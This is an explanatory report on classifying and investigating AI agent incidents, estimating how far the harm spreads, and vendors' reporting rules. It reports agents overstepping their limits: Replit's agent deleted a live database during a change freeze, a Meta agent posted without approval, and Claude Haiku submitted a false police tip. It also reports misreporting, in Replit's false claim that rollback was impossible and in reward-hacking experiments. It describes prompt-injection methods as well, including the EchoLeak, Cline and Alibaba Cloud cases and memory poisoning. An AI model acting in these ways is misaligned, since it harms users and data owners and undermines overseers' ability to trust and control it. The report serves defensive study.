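In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta employees had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

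The Information first reported the incident after seeing internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed it. The Verge's article, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had done further checks. Meta also said that no user data was mishandled, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there was no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

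The exposure happened because an employee followed false technical advice, so this is a corrupted-output error, with the model's own error as the likely source and text as the effect. Both headlines call the agent "rogue", which draws attention to the unapproved post, but the post alone would have exposed nothing. The post should have a second entry, as an error in the choice of tool. It showed the advice to people who hadn't asked the agent for anything, which may be how the advice reached the employee.

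The public accounts don't explain what the advice was or why it was wrong. The Verge couldn't establish whether the engineer had planned to post the answer anyway. An attack seems unlikely, but the agent was reading a question written by someone other than its user, so a full investigation would have to check that text.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that offers tools for building software. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This broke the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission," as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

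The deletion is well supported. Lemkin described it publicly as it happened, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, calling this "unacceptable". The reason for it is much less certain. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies attributed the deletion to panic after some database queries came back empty. That explanation is weak evidence because it came from the same model after the event.

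The freeze would have forbidden the change even if the database had really been empty, as the agent believed. The empty results may have misled the agent and contributed to the error, but that is a weak reason to classify it as a corrupted-output error.

There is also no public evidence of planted text, so the deletion fits neither original class. It is an unprompted harmful action. On the grid, its source is the model's own error and its effect is a change in tool choice, because the agent ran commands when it should have run none.

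The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling back the database, but he tried anyway and recovered it. The false statement is a separate error that affected only text. If Lemkin had relied on it, he could have lost the data permanently. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such claims. An investigator should therefore check an agent's statements about the damage as carefully as its explanation of the cause.

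### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model submitted a message saying "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect.

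According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The police confirmed the date and said the tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic disclosed the event on 9 October, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

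This incident falls outside both classes, and the closest description is again an unprompted harmful action. The message was false, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody relied on it, so it was not a corrupted-output error. It would have been one if a detective had spent a week looking for the imaginary suspect. Control hijacking doesn't fit either, because no account mentions planted text telling the model to submit a tip.

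The grid entry is the model's own error, affecting the choice of tool. The mistake was submitting the form at all, because the model had witnessed nothing and had no honest tip to send. An analyst could instead place the error in the tool's arguments, since the instructions allowed forms and the false statement was in the text of this one, but removing the falsehood would have left nothing to report.

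The Replit agent broke an explicit instruction, whereas Haiku did something its instructions had failed to forbid. The test probably contributed to Haiku's error, because a model that has to invent tasks for live web pages will sometimes invent a reason to fill in a form. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on an undisclosed government website instead of stopping before submission.

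Whether the police tip was an incident or only a hazard is debatable. It led to no investigation, but the police had to deal with it, and they said such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's headline. Most of what the public knows about the run comes from Anthropic, which made the model and set the task.

### How often agents do harm with no adversary

The registry lists 92 failures with no adversary, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. These suggest that events like the Replit incident and the police tip are common, at least among events that become public, although fewer than 92 of the failures closely resemble those two.

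Some failures with no adversary are ordinary corrupted-output errors, such as a misread digit that sends a payment to the wrong account. The registry doesn't separate those from harmful actions like the Replit deletion. It also includes failures of physical machines, such as robots, that may not involve language models. Subtracting the registry's published subtotals shows that 44 of the 92 did not involve generative AI.

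Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 38 were failures with no adversary, and 34 of these caused realised harm. Another 56 were attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, 44 of them with realised harm. Of the 81 records in which a generative agent's action led to realised harm, 42% had no adversary, so an investigator who begins by looking for an attacker could easily be looking for one who doesn't exist.

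Many tests of agents cover only attacks. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that combines 17 tools a user might need with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. Every case puts an attacker's instruction in a tool's response, so none tests what an agent does when nobody is attacking it. The cases correspond to enterprise assistants, browser agents and coding agents, three of the registry's twelve kinds of system.

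An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent and still delete a database during a freeze. This isn't a defect in InjecAgent, which its developers built to test injection. To test for failures like the deletion, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the agent's permissions, the system's state and the recovery options, with no attacker's text present.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

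In June 2025 researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work documents and mail, send confidential data to an outsider. The user didn't have to click on anything, because Copilot could retrieve the email while answering a request from the user.

The title of a paper on the EchoLeak flaw describes it as a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstrated capability because they found no documented harm to a customer. "Real-world" refers to the product, which was in commercial use. Readers who think it refers to the victims would mistake a security finding for a data breach.

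If an attacker had successfully exploited the EchoLeak flaw, the result would have been a control-hijacking error whose source was a planted command. EchoLeak has no known victims, so it is a hazard under the definitions used here, though a successful theft might have gone unnoticed.

The effect is harder to record because, in such an attack, the model may produce only text while the surrounding software makes the request that sends data out. Kumar and colleagues describe Copilot as automatically retrieving and rendering the email, meaning that the software processed it for display. They treat a request made this way as the agent's action if no person makes a choice in between. The effect therefore counts as a change in the choice of tool. The log may still show no tool call, so an investigator who looked only at tool calls could miss the leak.

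It also remains unclear how the model interpreted the email, which Ezell and colleagues couldn't determine from the public advisories.

### The Cline package compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a separate agent, built on Claude, to sort the bug reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent by posting a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer that hosted it.

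Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that a command hidden in a report's title could get the agent to run an attacker's code. The code could then tamper with stored files that another automated job used when preparing new releases. That job had access to the tokens (secret keys) for publishing Cline's software.

On 17 February 2026, someone used one of these tokens to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate agent they hadn't asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

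The evidence that someone hijacked the sorting agent is strong but indirect. Bargury (2026) used an AI tool to help reconstruct the attack and recovered a deleted bug report from a public archive (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*). The report was posted on 28 January with an instruction in its title for Claude to install a package before continuing. About five minutes later, the report was closed and its title was changed to "user error".

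*Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the vulnerability, which Khan discovered and reported to Cline on 1 January. Khan tested similar titles on a copy of the project, and Claude ran the planted command every time. He also found signs of tampering in the release job between 31 January and 3 February, a few days after the bug report that Bargury recovered.

Nobody has published the agent's log from 28 January, which would show whether it obeyed the title. Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the attacker got in through the sorting agent, though he considered it the most obvious route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) likewise states that the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. Khan's test shows that the attack could work, but a replay of the original run would be better evidence that it did.

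This was most likely a control-hijacking error in which the agent took planted text as a command and chose a different tool as a result. The command was in the report's title, which the surrounding program had copied into the agent's task prompt. Like the promotional prompts that Microsoft found, it didn't come from a tool result.

OpenClaw got onto people's computers because of a person's mistake as well as the hijack. Cline didn't act on Khan's private report until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The harm followed eight days later. A VERIS record could include both the mistake and the attack, but the grid describes only what happened to the agent.

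The attacker's intentions are uncertain too. Bargury thinks the person was probably hunting for bugs and wanted to demonstrate the flaw, because the added software was harmless in itself. It still caused harm, because people received software they hadn't agreed to install. This case is probably one of the registry's two responsible disclosures with realised harm. The entry describes someone using an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

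### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to agents

In early December 2026, a developer in China was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return errors containing a long block of English text addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text contained requests for the computer's login name, its public IP address, and the agent's model, tools, and instructions, none of which the queries needed.

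The developer checked whether somebody had intercepted the connection. A separate program received the same text over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's address, and the address pointed to the company's servers. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would no longer return such measures as prompts.

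The developer sent nothing back, and no evidence has emerged that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any data. The case is therefore an attempted control hijacking with no known harm. It counts as an attempt even if the company's purpose was security, because the definition depends on the user's intent, and this user had asked only for information about cloud services.

The source is planted text, but its form is unclear. The message claimed that an "analysis proxy" needed the information before it could continue. A model might treat this as a command, or it might believe the false claim about how the service worked and send the information to complete the user's task. No agent is known to have complied, so there is no run to replay. The intended effect was a change in tool choice, because the agent would have had to send data to an address given in the prompt.

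Choi and colleagues' distinction between trusted and untrusted data is hard to apply here, because they treat what a tool generates itself as trusted, and the tool's provider wrote the planted text. An investigator listing everyone who could have written a passage should therefore include the companies that run the agent's tools. The response really did come from the provider, so verifying its source would not have helped.

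Some details still conflict. Alibaba Cloud blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer later got the prompt after a single request that carried the tool's identifier. Another user of the same forum couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

### The seven cases compared

The table gives the most likely classification of each case. Where there were two errors, it lists the one that did the main harm.

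| Case | Source | Effect | Original class | Harm | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, ruling in 2024 | Not established | Text only | Corrupted output | Customer overpaid | Whether the chatbot used AI |
| Meta, March 2026 | Model's own error | Text only | Corrupted output | Data exposed to employees; no known misuse | What the advice was |
| Replit, July 2025 | Model's own error | Choice of tool | Neither | Live data deleted, later recovered | Why the agent acted |
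| Police tip, July 2026 | Model's own error | Choice of tool | Neither | Slight, if any | Whether it counts as an incident |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Planted text taken as a command | Choice of tool | Control hijacking, demonstrated only | None documented | How the model interpreted the email |
| Cline, February 2026 | Planted text taken as a command | Choice of tool | Control hijacking | Unrequested software installed | Whether the agent obeyed the planted title |
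| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Planted text, form unclear | Choice of tool, if an agent had complied | Control hijacking, attempted | None known | Whether any agent sent data |

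## Estimating how far the harm can spread

The recorded harm may be only part of an incident, so an analyst has to estimate what other harm has already happened or could still happen. Air Canada had to compensate one customer, but its chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to others. In the Cline case, the altered package appeared 20 days after someone posted the planted command.

How far the harm from wrong content spreads depends on how many people or systems receive it and what share of them act on it. For a hijack, it depends on the agent's permissions, the data it can reach, the other agents that trust it, and how long it takes someone to stop it.

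### Two calculations for one accounts agent

Suppose a large company uses an accounts agent like the one in the Harrow Paper example. All the figures here are constructed for illustration. The agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and misreads 0.2% of them, which is 20 invoices. The company's checks catch 90% of those errors, and each of the remaining two costs an average of €1,500. The expected loss is

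10,000 × 0.002 × 0.10 × €1,500 = €3,000 a month.

If the errors are independent, the company should see five or more losses in only about one month in 20. But errors often share a cause. If all 20 errors come from one supplier's new invoice layout, and the checks miss that kind of error, the company loses €30,000 in a month.

Now suppose the payment tool accepts up to €50,000 at a time and a person reviews the account after every 40 payments. A single message with a hidden command could then cost up to

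€50,000 × 40 = €2,000,000.

Using the €1,500 average here would give only €60,000. That average comes from accidents, whereas an attacker would ask for the largest payment the tool allows.

The €2 million is the maximum loss. The actual loss could be smaller, because the model might ignore the command or the bank might block the payments. To compare the €2 million with the €3,000 lost each month to misread invoices, the company needs to know how likely a hijack is. If every hijack caused the maximum loss, a 0.15% chance of one each month, or about one every 55 years, would cost as much on average as the misread invoices. The company could hardly establish from its own records that its risk was lower than that. It might also survive a steady loss of €3,000 a month but not a sudden loss of €2 million.

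The maximum harm depends on the form of the attack. The forged field in case (c) redirects a payment the agent was already going to make, so it puts only that payment at risk. But if the agent saves the forged account number, every later payment to Harrow Paper is also at risk until someone notices.

Estimating the damage from an unprompted harmful action requires parts of both calculations. Such an action happens at some rate, like a misreading, but the agent's permissions determine how bad it can be. The PocketOS agent deleted a database and its backups in one call, with no known attacker. The worst outcome is less likely when nobody is aiming for it, but the average loss from misread invoices would still be a poor estimate of the damage such an agent could do.

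### When wrong answers outweigh a hijack

The ranking can reverse when a service has a very large audience. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, reach more than 2 billion users.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the AI company Oumi tested the overviews on 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model.

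The article multiplies the 9% error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That total depends heavily on the share of searches that produce an overview, and the calculation assumes all of them do. When Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from the US in March and April 2026, only 13.7% produced one.

| Share of searches with an overview | Wrong overviews a year, at a 9% error rate |
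|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion |
| 50% | 225 billion |
| 13.7% | 62 billion |

The middle row matches the upper figure that Chandler (2026) reports in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*. The last row may be too low, because trending searches include a lot of sport and relatively few questions, and questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time.

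Even 62 billion wrong overviews a year is about 170 million a day. If one in a thousand cost its reader €12, a day's losses would slightly exceed the €2 million ceiling for the hijacked accounts agent. The €12 and the one in a thousand are invented, and neither study measured anything like them. Many errors cost nothing, such as one overview's claim that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 rather than 1986. A wrong answer about a medicine could be far more serious, so an analyst should estimate the loss separately for each subject.

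The error rate is also uncertain. Google objects that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reflects actual use better because it draws on real traffic. It shows at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of responses from one GPT-5 model and 11.6% from another. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

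Error rates per claim and per answer can differ greatly. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of them. An average overview contained about 13 claims, so if the errors were independent, roughly 30% of overviews would contain at least one contradicted claim. Reported rates also depend on the review standard. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, found that changing only this standard raised the share of notes with a reported error from 28% to 97%.

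The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* also objects that the Oumi test doesn't show whether ordinary search results would have served people better. The total number of wrong answers therefore overstates the harm that the overviews add.

### What to search for

For wrong content, the analyst should start with the wrong statement and follow it forward, looking for:

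* every copy, including sent messages, saved documents, database records and summaries made from it
* other outputs that may share its cause, such as invoices with the same layout
* every person or system that received it
* each decision that someone based on it.

For a hijack, the analyst should start when the planted text entered the agent's context, even if the first known harm came weeks later. The search should cover:

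* every credential the agent held or could read, and any use of it since
* the data the agent read, and the full arguments of every tool call
* every file, memory entry and reusable skill (a saved set of instructions for a task) that the agent created or changed
* every agent that received its messages or read its files, and what those agents did next
* other documents containing the same planted text, and other agents that read them.

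The analyst needs each tool call's full arguments because an agent can disclose data in an otherwise normal call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* tested five model configurations on preparing a product offer using invented customer profiles. In 60 of 120 runs, the model put protected details such as age or income into the tool call, where someone who read only the agent's final answer might never see them.

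A text search can miss planted text because memory systems may paraphrase it. The saved entry may also fail to record where the text came from. In an example from *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), a web page tells an agent to resume a certain workflow, and the agent saves this as the user's usual workflow. The analyst should therefore review every entry written after the planted text arrived. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested planted text in session context, memory and reusable skills, and found that agents were most vulnerable to text planted in skills.

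Telling the agent to stop may not end the incident. In Xu and colleagues' tests of malicious memory entries, explicit corrections failed in every trial because the entries remained in memory. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* tested 20 models and found that they recovered from planted facts that contradicted their training, but not from planted preferences or personas. A supplier's account number is unlikely to be in the training data, so a model would probably have no basis for correcting a forged one.

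An analyst can stop following a misread number after tracing every copy and every decision based on it. But after a hijack, the company has to treat an exposed password as stolen, even if there is no sign that anyone has used it.

### Spread from one agent to another

There may be many downstream agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how harm can spread through messages, shared memory, and data that tools pass on or write to shared files. Some agents with harmful goals passed those goals on through shared files after researchers turned off the agents' memory.

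Bad behaviour can spread this way even without text written by an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking its instructions. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had written in the previous round, and Vaid made one agent in each network cheat every time.

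Vaid had also placed honest agents in the networks. When they stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Their warnings kept the share to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

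Bad work can spread even after a reviewer rejects it. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. An analyst should therefore include rejected work when tracing what other agents read. The model also matters. The networks used GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat.

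*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied planted ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, agents met in pairs and exchanged messages. Each agent then lost its conversation but kept its files. An idea tends to spread exponentially when each affected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance that one meeting passes the idea on. At *p* = 0.2, that means more than five others.

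Some ideas lasted through ten such steps, but their content often changed. One message promoting American dominance turned into a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Harmful ideas spread less readily than benign ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

False claims can spread in a similar way. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in groups of cooperating agents and modelled what happened. Let *s*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim, β the chance that one agent's output passes it to another in a round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it. In the next round,

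new *s*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ + (1 − *s*ᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ)],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

While few agents hold the false claim, it tends to spread if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. ρ rises as agents read more of one another's work in loops, and it is 4 in a group of five where every agent reads all the others. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for decentralised groups, so βρ would be 1.48 in such a group, far above δ. Across the four arrangements they fitted, the final share of agents holding the false claim was between 82% and 100%.

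This test predicts whether an error will keep growing, not how far it can spread. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last. If one agent reads invoices and another pays them, a misread digit can do harm after a single step.

An attack can also spread between agents that share a model call. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a system in which one call chose the actions of two robots, Alice and Bob. Planted text in Alice's observations affected Bob in 60% of runs in one test and 100% in another. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread. The percentages are rough because each test had only five runs, but an analyst should still check whether agents that look separate share a prompt.

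### Spread through shared memory without an attack

Companies sometimes let several employees use one agent with a shared memory. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested what happens when the agent applies one person's harmless preference to another. In their example, a user asks for a count of last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition, and a later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets a wrong count, with no warning.

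The researchers wrote such preferences for two clinical databases and a Slack workspace, then paired them with related tasks the agent normally completed correctly. The saved preference changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The runs used GPT-4o, an old model. The researchers also chose the pairs to reveal the problem, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

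If someone relies on the wrong patient count, the incident is a corrupted-output error, even though the error spread through memory as a hijack might. An analyst who searched only for copies of the wrong count would miss the saved preference, which could produce different wrong answers for other users. Whenever an agent saves information between tasks, an analyst therefore needs to search its memory for either class of error.

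### What can still be undone

The estimate should separate losses that the company can reverse from those it can't. Replit's customer recovered his deleted database, but a company can't undo the disclosure of a confidential file once a stranger has read it. In the constructed hijack, if the bank could recall 60% of the money on the same day, the maximum loss would fall from €2 million to €800,000. The recall works only if the company notices the hijack in time, so the analyst should begin with payments and other actions that have a deadline for reversal.

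Wrong content can have permanent effects even when it is easy to correct. Air Canada could have changed the chatbot's answer in minutes, but Moffatt had already bought the tickets and flown. People who read the old version of a web page and never return also won't see the correction. For each decision on the list, the analyst should record whether someone can still change it, who needs to know, and by when.

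### What severity scores leave out

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily someone could exploit it and how much that would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Version 4.0 rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. For agents, OWASP advises counting every system the agent can reach through its tools and its messages to other agents, which works reasonably well for a hijack.

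CVSS has little to measure when a digit is misread, because there is no attacker and there may be no vulnerability. It also doesn't count how many people receive a wrong answer, how many act on it, or how much it harms them. In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) similarly argues that the harm from a model's hateful language depends on the audience, and is much worse in a children's book than on an internal page. Barlow works for Intigriti, which sells customised severity scoring, but the objection follows from what CVSS measures.

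OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds the agent's own characteristics. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* in March. The formula is

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*.

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They cover autonomy, tools, control through natural language, awareness of context, variable behaviour, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and self-modification. *T* reflects whether attackers are using the flaw and is normally 0.97. *M* falls from 1 to 0.67 as the company's protections get stronger.

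Suppose the hidden-command flaw in the accounts agent has a CVSS score of 7.0. The agent gets 1 each for autonomy and natural-language control, 0.5 each for tools, context, variable behaviour, opacity and memory, and 0 for the remaining factors, so *F* is 4.5. With no effective protections, the AIVSS score is 8.3, or "High".

None of the ten factors measures how many people the agent's output reaches or whether the company can undo the harm. The score is also only loosely related to the size of a possible loss. Lowering the payment limit from €50,000 to €500 would reduce the ceiling from €2 million to €20,000. Even if the company's protections then earned the lowest value of *M*, the score would fall only from 8.3 to 5.6.

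AIVSS is even less suitable for wrong content. If an analyst entered a misread digit with a CVSS score of zero, the same agent would still get 4.4, or "Medium". Any other error by that agent with a CVSS score of zero would get the same result, whether it cost one customer €5 or misled a million people, because the score would depend only on the agent.

OWASP warns that an increase in AIVSS score from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as one from 9 to 10, and that averaging scores is meaningless. A company can use the scores to decide which flaws to repair first, but it can't multiply a score by the number of affected customers to estimate its losses.

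## Deciding what to report, and to whom

Whatever caused the Harrow Paper payment, the company should call its bank first, because a recall has a deadline and the bank doesn't need to know why the agent chose the wrong account. Who else to tell depends on the cause. If the model misread a digit, the agent's vendor will probably want the details through an ordinary feedback form. If the invoice contained a hidden command, the company should report it to the vendor's security team and to Harrow Paper, whose email someone may have broken into. If the attack exposed personal data, the company may also have to notify a regulator within three days.

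Vendors write their reporting rules mostly for outside researchers, who may earn a bug bounty for finding a flaw. The rules also help a company that has had an incident, because they show which team takes reports and what evidence it wants.

### Microsoft rates what the attacker gains

Microsoft's severity table for flaws in its AI products covers prompt injection that has a specific security impact, and the rating depends on that impact. A flaw that lets an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click at least once. EchoLeak, which needed no click, matches the critical description.

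Microsoft handles content problems separately. It decides only whether they are in scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. One category covers false, misleading or incomplete content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". An ordinary hallucination involves no such intent, so it seems to fall outside this category, although Microsoft says its list of categories isn't exhaustive.

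If Microsoft had made the accounts agent, the hidden command in case (b) would be rated critical, because the agent paid a thief without anyone clicking on anything. The forged field in case (c) contains no instruction, so it doesn't quite fit Microsoft's definition of prompt injection. It does fit the table's entry for input perturbation, which covers changes to an otherwise valid input that make a model produce an incorrect output. Microsoft's example is an altered image, but the wording also fits a forged block in a genuine invoice. Both entries have the same severity ratings, so planting a fact instead of a command would not change the rating. No entry in the table covers the misread digit in case (a), which involved no attacker.

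This focus on attackers dates back to at least 2019. Microsoft's earlier guidance on rating AI flaws (Marshall, Parikh et al., 2019) drew on research into both deliberate and accidental machine learning failures but covered only the deliberate ones.

In a version of its Copilot bounty rules last revised in November 2024, Microsoft offered between $4,000 and $30,000 for critical and important flaws. It normally paid nothing for inaccurate answers, or for prompt injections that affected only the attacker. It also excluded cases in which a model only appeared to run a researcher's code. A model's statement that it ran a command may be a hallucination, so an incident report should include the log of the command.

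### Which prompt injections Google accepts

When Google opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The programme pays most for reports of "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data and clearly affect security, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Reporting a rogue action in a flagship product, such as Gemini or Google Search, can earn up to $20,000, and bonuses for a novel or well-written report can raise that to $30,000. Reporting a way to steal sensitive data can earn up to $15,000.

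News reports disagreed about whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* listed it as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar listed it among the flaws covered. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gave two examples of attacks that Google wants reported. In one, a planted prompt makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, it makes an assistant summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

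Google's own rules explain the disagreement. Until October 2025, Google handled AI reports under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. It rejected false or misleading content that people generate in their own sessions, and gave jailbreaks and hallucinations as examples.

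The new programme appears to keep that distinction. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a reward programme is the wrong format for content-related issues, but the same article lists changes to a victim's account and leaks of sensitive data among the qualifying attacks. An injection can cause those effects, so Google pays for one that unlocks a victim's door but treats one that only makes Gemini write something strange as a content problem. SecurityWeek's statement is accurate for content problems but too broad for prompt injection in general.

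Google directs reports of content problems to the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this function records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. A company that reports a misread invoice by email should include the same details.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety problems to its existing one for security flaws. The new bounty covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. The attack must work at least half the time.

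A replay test can show whether an attack meets OpenAI's 50% threshold, but 20 runs may be too few. In the constructed replay of the Harrow Paper incident, the hidden command worked in 14 of 20 runs, or 70%, but the 95% interval started at 48%, just below the threshold. The threshold also excludes attacks that become dangerous through repetition. An attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. A company shouldn't assume an attack is harmless just because it falls below OpenAI's threshold.

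OpenAI's programme also covers potentially harmful actions by its agents that aren't on its list, provided the report shows plausible and material harm. The wording doesn't require an attacker, so an agent that splits a bill to avoid an approval limit might qualify. This makes the programme one of the few published routes for reporting an unprompted harmful action. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so choosing the wrong form shouldn't matter much.

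Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, but a researcher whose injection gets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a command without asking permission could report it as a flaw in the permission check. Anthropic says it still welcomes such reports, but will probably close many as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes separate programmes that Anthropic has run by invitation for attacks on the model's safeguards.

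0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in many companies' AI products, has the simplest rule. Its *Program Scope* puts a report under applications if the attacker can read, write or execute something through the application, and under models if the flaw affects only the model's output. This is almost the same distinction as the one between "text only" and the other two effects in the grid of source and effect. Vendors' rules thus depend on what an attack changed and whether it had a victim, and much less on how the model interpreted the planted text.

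### What 264 vendors accept

The largest companies may not be typical. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that make products with substantial AI capabilities. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, not even an email address, and that only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. For each problem, the table shows the share of policies that accepted reports of it, counting only policies that took a position on that problem.

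| Problem named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The researchers' summary gives 17% for hallucination, but their counts come to 14%. Seven mentions are too few to conclude much about the industry from either figure. The order of the categories is more informative, because it shows that vendors nearly always accept a problem they can describe as a broken security rule and usually reject one they can describe only as bad content. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before OpenAI and Google opened their current programmes.

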